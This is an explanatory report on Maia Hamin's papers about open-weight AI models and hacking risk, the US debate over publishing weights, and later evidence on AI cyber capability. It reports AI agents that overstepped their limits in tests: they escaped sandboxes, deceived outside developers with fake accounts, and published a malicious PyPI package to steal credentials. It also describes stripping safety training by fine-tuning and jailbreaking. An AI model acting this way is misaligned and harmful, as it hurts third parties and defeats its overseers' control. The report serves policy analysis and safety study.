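# Maia Hamin's writing on open-weight AI models and their security risks

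## Hamin's papers and the US debate over open model weights

Maia Hamin, a cybersecurity and technology policy researcher, co-wrote two papers on AI and hacking in 2024. Both deal in part with open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. In *Hacking with AI*, Hamin and Scott (2024) argued that safety rules should leave room for open release unless there is evidence that models give hackers much more help than existing tools do. They also argued that the most capable models should be tested, whether open or closed.

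Six months later, Hamin, Lin and Herr (2024) wrote in *AI in cyber and software security* that openness gives defenders cheaper tools but leaves developers fewer ways to prevent misuse. The two papers are part of a debate in Washington over whether the government should restrict the publication of weights.

### What it means to publish a model's weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine what output it produces from an input, such as a typed question. To train the model, the developer runs it on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come closer to the objective. For a large language model, the examples can amount to trillions of tokens, which are fragments of text. The result is a set of files containing billions of numbers. Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B, for example, has about 13 billion.

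The developer of a closed model keeps those files. Users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and receive only the answers. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran a public consultation on the subject, described what changes when a developer publishes the files. Users can then adapt the model in ways its developer never planned and run it on their own or rented computers. The developer no longer sees what they do with it.

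That loss of sight matters because some safeguards against misuse work only when requests pass through the developer's service. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, or monitoring that leads the developer to close an abuser's account. These outside safeguards do not apply when someone runs a downloaded copy. Bypassing the developer's service also has a benefit, as NTIA pointed out, because a hospital or a bank can use an open model without handing its data to the developer.

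Trained refusals do come with the weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning is a common technique with many good uses. For instance, a user might teach a model a language that was missing from its original training data, with far less computing power and skill than it takes to train a model from scratch. To remove refusals, a user trains the model on examples of it complying with requests it used to refuse. Hamin and Scott cited Pranav Gade and colleagues, who reported in October 2023 that they had cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B. Anyone who does this can share the altered model, so others don't have to repeat the work.

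Closed models also have weaknesses. Users get around refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts worded to make a model ignore its safety training, and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. NTIA still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. A central dispute in 2024 was how much this difference matters to actual hackers.

Publication is also irreversible. A developer can take the files down from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded them can share them elsewhere. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut off. NTIA thought takedown requests were somewhat more feasible for very large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial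 data centres. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, still starts from the premise that nobody can recall released weights.

Timing matters for a rule that depends on evidence. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer can restrict the service, but copies of an open model stay in circulation even if the discovery informs decisions about later models. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might become available only after someone had built or released a model with such abilities.

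There are many arrangements between the two extremes. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages and watch for problems at each one, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce. Hamin and Scott listed source code and training data alongside weights as things a developer can publish, and a company may release the weights while keeping the other two private. Hamin's papers often use "open" or "open-source" where others would say "open-weight", but their argument about misuse mostly concerns the weights, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

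### Hamin's career and the two papers

Hamin came to the subject from software engineering. According to the staff profile *Maia Hamin*, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Hamin worked at the data-analysis company Palantir on a team that built privacy and data-security protections for public and private clients. A fellowship from TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, led to a post with Senator Ron Wyden, where Hamin worked on legislation and oversight in cybersecurity, privacy, AI and internet governance. Hamin then joined the Atlantic Council and became associate director of its Cyber Statecraft Initiative. The work there covered open-source software, cloud computing and software liability as well as AI. The 2024 papers reflect this work, repeatedly comparing AI models with the search engines and scanning tools hackers already use.

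Hamin and Stewart Scott published "Hacking with AI" on 15 February 2024. They divided a cyberattack into phases and used published research and a small experiment of their own to assess whether generative AI helps beginners or experts in each phase. The second of their four closing recommendations to policymakers concerns open models. The August paper, by Hamin, Jennifer Lin and the initiative's senior director, Trey Herr, is a shorter brief on what drives the opportunities and risks of AI in security. They describe three factors as increasing both the opportunities and the risks: openness, specific skills such as finding software vulnerabilities, and the degree to which users can trust a model's output.

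The relevant writing consists of only one recommendation in the first paper, a two-paragraph passage in the second, and some scattered remarks. Neither paper attributes its passages on open models to a single author, and the views in them belong to the co-authors jointly.

By the time the second paper came out, Hamin was on leave from the Atlantic Council and working for the government. *Maia Hamin*, an older profile from the council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes an assignment to the US AI Safety Institute under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from outside. A note in the August paper says that Hamin's contributions predate the assignment and that the views expressed are not the institute's. The institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the department had just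 published its own conclusions on open weights through NTIA. Without the note, a reader could have mistaken the think-tank paper for a government position.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Hamin's publications there concern AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman wrote about agents that cheat on tests of their abilities, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised public comments on agent security. The center has also assessed open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies. These assessments are the agency's and do not necessarily reflect Hamin's personal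 views on releasing model weights.

### The executive order and the consultation

Meta's Llama models did much to start the debate. In May 2023 Cade Metz and Mike Isaac reported in the New York Times that Meta had decided to give its AI technology away, and Llama 2 followed that year. By early 2024 Google, Mistral, Stability AI and others had also released models with public weights. Hamin and Scott cited the Times article when they described large labs' argument that advanced models are safe to offer through an API but unsafe for competitors to publish. They advised officials to be sceptical of this argument.

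On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe development and use of AI, which introduced the legal term "dual-use foundation model". To count as one, a model has to meet several conditions. Its developer must have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from raw material without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. And it must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order has three examples of such tasks:

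- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, against many kinds of target;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against those uses. Together with the wording about easy modification, this means officials were to judge a model by what it could do once someone had removed those safeguards. Hamin and Scott wanted developers to apply the same approach to safety tests, and recommended that they report results for versions with and without safeguards.

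The order gave the Commerce Department two instructions based on this definition. The first was to require companies developing potential dual-use models to report to the government, including on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. The order set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used to build a model, which the commerce secretary could change. The second instruction, in Section 4.6, was to consult the public, through NTIA, on the risks and benefits of dual-use models with widely available weights, and to send the president a report with recommendations. Neither instruction restricted the release of any model, and Hamin and Scott noted that the order had no explicit mechanism for the government to stop the release of a high-risk one.

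Their paper appeared between the order and the consultation, and part of it addresses the coming report. They asked the department to identify the main technologies for managing AI risk and determine which are compatible with open models. They cited watermarks, hidden marks that identify content as AI-generated, as a doubtful case because it was unclear whether an open model could include one that users couldn't remove. They also asked that any limit on open release be based on test results and a comparison with existing software, and that officials take into account what would be lost with less openness.

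Eleven days later, on 26 February 2024, NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, with a deadline of 27 March. It posed nine numbered questions, most with several parts, and some of them address topics that Hamin and Scott also discuss. NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and information resources, and what lessons could be drawn from the history of open-source software. It asked how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation. It also asked what "widely available" should mean, and whether the definition should depend on a number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million.

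The scope was looser than the order's definition. NTIA invited comments on models outside that definition, and its report used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, applying the second term to Mixtral 8x7B, for example. The label in NTIA's report therefore does not mean that tests had found a model to be dangerous.

NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, urged it to refrain from restrictions. The center expected restrictions to do little about the risks while slowing innovation and reducing competition, and it compared the debate to earlier disputes over encryption. The Center for AI Policy, in *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), wanted the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and to get better at forecasting when highly capable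 AI might arrive. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2024) argued that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways. Withers added that rising costs and secrecy might make open models take longer to match closed ones.

Hamin and Scott's position falls between the first two of these. Like the Center for Data Innovation, they made openness the default, but they would reconsider it if a model gave hackers a step change in ability.

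NTIA's report, published on 30 July 2024, found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The paper by Hamin, Lin and Herr came out on 19 August, but it is not a reply to the report. It does not discuss NTIA's findings, and many of its web references carry an access date of 30 June, a month before the report appeared. In October, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argued in *Open-Access AI* that enthusiasts had oversold open-weight models as a route to democratisation, innovation and accountability.

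President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the definition lost its legal force. A new order in 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order's cybersecurity provisions as an expansion of voluntary national security oversight that stops short of formal licensing. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. According to Uren, one American aim was to protect investment in the country's own frontier models. Hamin and Scott's test for hacking ability was not meant to address that commercial concern.

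## How much AI helps hackers

Hamin and Scott's case for leaving room for open release depends on their judgement in early 2024 that AI models gave hackers some help, but little beyond what existing tools already provided. Several of the findings behind that judgement no longer hold.

### Five phases and two kinds of attacker

The research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. Hamin and Scott merged its 14 steps into five phases. In reconnaissance, an attacker collects information about a target, such as employees' names or the software it runs. Gaining access means getting a first foothold, for instance by stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw. In escalation and lateral movement, the attacker acquires greater privileges and moves to more valuable machines. Impact is what the attacker came to do, such as stealing files or encrypting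 them for ransom. Evasion of defences means staying hidden throughout the attack.

For each phase, Hamin and Scott asked whether AI made skilled attackers, such as state-backed groups, more capable, and whether it let less skilled people take part or attack more targets. The first effect would threaten sensitive, well-guarded systems, while the second would mean more ordinary crime against organisations that already struggle to keep it out. The table, which follows their analysis, gives the access phase two rows because models did well at deceiving people and badly at finding flaws in code. The last column combines how likely they thought improvement was with how much harm it would do.

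| Phase | Helps skilled attackers? | Helps unskilled attackers? | Risk if models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Maybe | Yes | Medium |
| Access: social engineering | Yes | Yes | High |
| Access: vulnerability discovery | No | No | High |
| Escalation and movement | No | Maybe | Medium |
| Impact | No | Maybe | Medium |
| Evasion of defences | No | No | High |

Social engineering, or tricking people into giving access, was the clearest case of AI helping hackers, though even there the evidence was mixed. Two studies had found that phishing emails written by models drew fewer clicks than emails written by people. The human writers in those studies were fairly expert, so Hamin and Scott reasoned that the main gains would go to beginners and to attackers writing in a foreign language. They expected skilled attackers to benefit more from faked voices and video. In reconnaissance,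 a model could save time by searching and summarising public information, but it would rarely find anything a patient person could not.

The evidence that AI helps hackers find vulnerabilities was much weaker. In a 2021 test, OpenAI's Codex did worse than rudimentary code-scanning tools. In 2023, GPT-3.5 hardly beat a program that guessed according to how common each type of flaw was. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities and poor at writing code to exploit them. Hamin and Scott still rated the future risk as high, because researchers were working hard on models that find vulnerabilities for defence, and attackers could use the results.

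Hamin and Scott found that AI gave hackers little help in the later phases of an attack. A model was not much use for writing ransomware unless the user already understood how it works, and criminals could buy ransomware ready-made anyway. One researcher had used ChatGPT to produce malware that escaped detection, but only by specifying the evasive features. Their findings largely agreed with an assessment the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published in January 2024. However, the NCSC expected AI to give unskilled attackers no benefit in lateral movement, while Hamin and Scott saw a slight one, based on their experiment.

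### The June 2023 experiment

Most accounts of hacking with ChatGPT came from experts who knew what to ask. To see how beginners would manage, Hamin and Scott ran a week-long test with four participants, three with no coding experience and one with three years of it. They played online "wargames", exercises that teach the basics of security testing. In one set, they searched a remote file system for hidden files and secrets, and in the other, they looked for weaknesses in a website. At each level, they had to find a hidden password to reach the next, harder one.

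On each level, a participant used either ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) or Google and other web resources. Hamin and Scott recorded how long each level took, how difficult the participant rated it and what the participant said about the tool.

ChatGPT was most useful for small, well-defined jobs, such as writing a command to find a particular file, which participants found much faster than searching the web. It helped less as the tasks became more open-ended, partly because beginners did not know what to ask. It also refused some broad questions about breaking into systems, though participants could often get an answer by rewording them. One participant said they had understood what they were doing better when they used web search.

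In one of the hardest levels, participants saw the code that had scrambled a piece of text and had to recover the original. ChatGPT often offered code that undid the steps in the wrong order. It could not run code at the time, but when participants asked what the output would be, it sometimes gave a prediction that looked like a result. In one case 25 of the 30 characters were in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, so the error was easy to miss. A wrong value like this misled one participant for more than an hour. An experienced programmer would probably have run the code and noticed the mismatch.

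The test had four participants, too few to estimate how much time a model saves, and Hamin and Scott reported observations and quotations rather than times and scores. The exercises had known solutions and no active defender. No skilled hackers took part, so the test could not show whether AI helps them, which was half of the paper's question. The test used GPT-3.5, which was not OpenAI's best model that June.

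The experiment is more useful for showing why a beginner might gain little, since a model helped users only to the extent that they could check its work. That ability matters less when the software can run its own code, read the error message and try again, as AI agents now do. Hamin and Scott suggested repeating the test with newer models.

### Three capabilities that would change the assessment

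Hamin and Scott named three capabilities that might call for more urgent policy:

- finding zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them, more efficiently than people or existing tools;
- making fake videos of people that nobody can tell from real ones, or defeating other biometric checks;
- carrying out several phases of an attack in sequence without human direction.

Hamin and Scott called the risk from autonomous attacks "extreme". Unskilled attackers could run many attacks at once, and skilled ones could build malware that was harder to detect. Malware usually contacts its operator for instructions, and defenders look for that traffic. A model running on the victim's machine could decide the next step without contacting the operator, but the attacker would need a copy of the weights to run it there. They also worried about whether developers could contain a model that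 acted on its own.

In 2023 they cited AgentBench, a test of 27 language models as agents, in which GPT-4 came first with a success rate of 42% on command-line tasks and 29% on web browsing. They thought such rates might be enough for reconnaissance, where failure has few consequences, but were still too low for a whole attack.

In August 2024, Hamin and colleagues kept the same three concerns but raised the bar for vulnerabilities to finding and exploiting new ones at an "above-human level". By then OpenAI had reported that state-affiliated hackers were using its models for research, scripts and phishing material. Hamin and colleagues took this as proof that the models were useful to hackers, but not necessarily as proof of a step change. Google's Project Zero security team had improved models' results by giving them tools, but still thought the models needed to improve substantially before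 they would affect a security researcher's daily work.

### Zero-days: the 2024 finding is out of date

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models exploited a zero-day to get out, according to Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). Three years earlier, GPT-4 had struggled to write exploits even for flaws that someone had already identified.

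The number of vulnerabilities being fixed also points to a large change. In November, the NCSC's chief executive said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. The chief executive added that AI was allowing people to find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Hamin and Scott's finding that language models do not outperform existing tools at vulnerability discovery is therefore out of date. The patch counts are evidence of speed and volume, but they do not show whether models beat the best human researchers on the same code, which is closer to the standard in the August paper.

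Attackers have been slower to exploit new flaws. At the start of November, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using agent software designed for security testing. This fits Hamin and Scott's 2024 prediction that less skilled attackers would still prefer social engineering and known, unpatched flaws to zero-days.

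### Impersonation: more autonomy, less evidence on deepfakes

The finding that AI helps with social engineering still holds, and models now do much more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used the company's Claude models to automate phishing. The group's AI workflows researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and monitored for successful break-ins. The human operator intervened mainly to refine the instructions.

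Models have also deceived people without anyone asking them to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access during a hacking test to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI acknowledged in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that some of the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press an outside software developer to accept harmful code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had tightened its controls.

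Neither case shows how convincing faked video and voices have become, which was the specific concern in both of Hamin's papers. Testers' and laboratories' reports contain less evidence about this than about the other two capabilities.

### Autonomous attacks: from 42% on simple tasks to whole networks

In February 2024 Hamin and Scott saw no evidence that a language model could complete several phases of an attack unaided. AISI now tests this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break through step by step. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, one simulating a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power used during an attempt added roughly the same amount of progress.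 The researchers saw no plateau, so a test that caps computing power may understate what an attacker with more of it could achieve.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the corporate attack. Two years earlier, the institute said, the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks" (quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). A later version of Mythos Preview finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

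AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives those results and a measure of the longer trend. The institute estimates how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the figure for leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks rated at eight hours or more, so the test was too easy to measure its limit.

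Those first two ranges were small, undefended networks, and the model started with access to them. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with safeguards off, so the result measures their ability rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

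There is also evidence from real systems, most of it accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests. In the exercises, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine and was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The cases involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

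In the most serious one, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and to get one it first tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

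Anthropic attributed the models' behavior to recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to explain away signs that their surroundings were real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the activity and no goal beyond the exercise, but the episode still supports Hamin and Scott's concern about containment.

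It is weaker evidence of exceptional technical skill. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The models stood out more for their persistence than for their methods.

### What real attackers do with AI

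Deliberate attacks show a similar shift. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. By September 2026 the company had seen AI used this way by every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

The cases that Anthropic describes contradict two more of the 2024 answers. Hamin and Scott had found that AI gave no real help with evading defences, but the Russian-linked group used agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they did not. Their answer on escalation and movement was "no" for skilled attackers and "maybe" for the rest. In 2026, criminals thought to be affiliates of the data-theft collective ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems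 in about three hours. In another of the collective's operations, agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate clients, in about 34 hours.

Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, nearly the opposite of what the 2023 experiment suggested about novices. The company chose its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are. People still picked the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. But the attackers used Anthropic's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

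On 24 November, Britain's NCSC said that the tools AI agents were using in current attacks offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. A week later, after the Zero Energy result, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as reported by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The two statements are compatible because the first was about attacks already under way and the second was about the most capable models, tested without safeguards.

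Hamin and Scott said they would reconsider open release if there were evidence of a step change in how much models help hackers. That evidence now exists for the leading closed models. The change so far is largely in speed, scale and autonomy, with few new techniques, but Hamin and Scott had already counted faster and more numerous attacks by unskilled people as a serious harm in the 2024 paper. Whether open-weight models meet the condition depends on how far they are behind closed models and how effective the safeguards around closed models are.

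## Whether open weights add risk that closed models do not

Hamin assesses the risk of open weights by comparing open models with closed ones. If a closed model gives a hacker nearly as much help as an open one, withholding the weights achieves little. Hamin and Scott claimed that the large laboratories had not yet shown their closed models to be much safer, but they did not claim that open models were harmless.

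### The argument from safeguards

Hamin and colleagues argued that much of what hackers want from a model, such as a script that searches a file system or the text of an urgent email, is also what ordinary users want. Even ransomware consists largely of functions that have innocent uses, which people can request separately. A developer who tries to block every request that might help a hacker will therefore block many legitimate ones. Hamin and colleagues noted that developers call this problem the "safety-utility tradeoff".

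Hamin and Scott concluded that safeguards on closed models miss much of what is useful for hacking, and that people had documented many ways around refusals. They advised policymakers to presume that safeguards barely reduce the risk from a model's abilities until developers offer much more thorough proof that they reduce it. By that standard, a laboratory that calls its own model safe behind an API and a competitor's open model unsafe should first have to show that its filters, monitoring and training reliably prevent abuse.

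Asking the laboratories for this proof is reasonable, since they hold the records of blocked requests and closed accounts. The presumption that safeguards do little is harder to defend. In Hamin and Scott's own experiment, refusals were fairly effective against beginners' broad questions about gaining greater privileges, so the safeguards of 2023 may have hindered novices but barely affected experts.

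Harmful outputs also look most like innocent work when each is considered alone. A developer that monitors its service can look at everything an account does over hours or days, and a series of ordinary requests may add up to an obvious attack. But even with that context, the developer cannot always tell whether the work is malicious, because professional security testers also break into networks, with their clients' permission.

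In August 2024 Hamin and colleagues conceded that closed models have some safety advantages. Open release prevents developers from monitoring API requests, and users can remove a model's trained refusals. Closed models seemed to be getting better at refusing openly malicious requests, so a model without safeguards would lose at least that modest protection. Developers can also watermark every output without guessing what the user intends, but users may be able to disable the watermark on an open model. Researchers had broken many proposed watermarks, however, so closed models did not have dependable ones either.

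Hamin and colleagues' most important concession was that open models might add more risk as models and safeguards improved. They called this added risk "marginal risk" and cited a paper that appeared twelve days after "Hacking with AI".

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. They set out six steps for assessing it:

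1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In a preliminary assessment of automated vulnerability detection, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had tools for this, and they knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for it with malicious intent. A closed model's developer would also struggle to tell attackers from defenders, since searching code for flaws is not in itself misuse. Hamin and Scott made the same point about hacking in general.

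The method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce. They also assumed, in their finding on vulnerabilities, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

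In an invented example, attackers make 100 harmful requests. A closed model answers 60 and blocks 40. An open model of equal ability, with its refusals removed, answers all 100. Search engines and existing hacking tools would have served 30 of the 40 blocked requests, so the open release adds 10 answers that attackers could not have found elsewhere. The other rows of the table change the safeguards, the strength of the models, or both.

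| Invented case | Closed model answers | Closed model blocks | Existing tools serve, of those blocked | Open release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Better safeguards | 20 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Stronger models | 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Both | 20 | 80 | 20 | 60 |

In the second row, there are twice as many blocked requests, and existing tools still serve three-quarters of them. In the third, the models can do things that older tools cannot, so those tools can serve a smaller share of the blocked requests. With both changes, the open release adds six times as much as at the start.

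Attackers who have the open model get all 100 requests served in every row, compared with 90, 80, 70 and 40 without it. Better safeguards on a closed model therefore reduce misuse only while no comparable open model is available, so the open model's marginal risk can rise even when closed models become safer.

The example treats all requests as equally harmful, ignores what each one costs, and assumes that the two models are equally capable. It also treats existing tools as fixed. But a model whose weights are public becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next release, so ten releases might together add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little.

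### How commenters and NTIA judged the risk

Several of the Kapoor paper's authors also took part in NTIA's consultation. In a comment published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), 21 scholars writing in a personal capacity asked the government to focus its analysis on marginal risk. They thought concern about misuse was justified, but saw too little evidence for a decisive recommendation. They said anyone who claimed that open models posed a unique danger should show how they differed from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models.

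The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, an expert group associated with the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was less sure whether open or closed models carried more risk. In its *Recommendations to NTIA on Open Models* (2024), the group wrote that closed models could in principle be monitored, but that developers still had many problems to solve before monitoring worked in practice. It also warned that distributing open models widely could amplify many risks.

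The Center for AI Policy's call to withhold the weights of high-risk models would require the government to identify such models before release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a stricter test in its *NTIA response* (2024). It argued that developers should release weights only if they can be confident of causing no significant harm. MIRI thought that the understanding of how models work internally and the available ways of reducing risk were both far from sufficient for the dangers of future systems.

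The disagreement is largely about what to do when the evidence is weak. The Stanford group saw weak evidence as a reason to hold off on restrictions, while MIRI saw it as a reason to hold off on release. Hamin and Scott were closer to the Stanford group. A government can lift a restriction but cannot undo a release, so their case is weaker the more harm a mistaken release would do.

Withers told NTIA that open models might take longer to match closed ones, and gave four reasons. Training a leading model would soon cost more than $1 billion. Laboratories were becoming secretive about their methods. High-quality training data was running short. And the leading companies were selling faster, cheaper versions of their models, which weakened one attraction of open ones. Mistral had already kept the weights of Mistral Large private after releasing those of its earlier flagship models.

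A longer delay would give defenders more time, but Withers also thought that tests of the released model could miss a danger. Sophisticated hacking requires material that is rarely public, such as working exploits and notes on how they were developed. A state that has such material could fine-tune an open model on it, and the model might then help that state much more than it helped its testers.

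In the *Public Safety* chapter of its July 2024 report, NTIA called the marginal cybersecurity risk of open weights unclear and thought it probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing abilities. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so open models might only continue the trend, and some hackers might not bother to rebuild their methods around these models. But a larger volume of attacks could overwhelm law enforcement. NTIA expected the biggest near-term effect in social engineering and phishing.

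The agency was also unsure how well safeguards worked. It noted that removing the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B had cost less than $200, and that developers of closed models had countermeasures that do not work reliably on open ones, such as screening customers' fine-tuning data. It thought closed models' protections "might end up providing significant additional protection". Hamin and Scott wanted officials to presume that these protections added no significant security until they saw proof that they did.

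NTIA also described how people can experiment freely on open weights and may discover attacks that work on closed models too. One method of bypassing Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. An open release can therefore weaken other companies' safeguards, although researchers can use the same experiments to improve them.

### How far open models are behind

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI measured the delay that Withers was trying to predict. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and looked for earlier closed models with similar results. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need an expert.

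GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. On the simulated corporate attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. It thought its setup slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tried to get their best possible performance.

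The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the corporate attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are prices per attempt, and DeepSeek's model got less far. On short tasks that DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek's cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For criminals who attack many targets and expect most attempts to fail, a low price could matter more than using a model that is a few months behind.

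The gap has therefore narrowed since 2025, although Withers had thought it might widen. Other results show a less clear trend. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry reports that the later open model GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch uses its own index of hacking ability, so its figure and AISI's are not directly comparable. AISI also cautioned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

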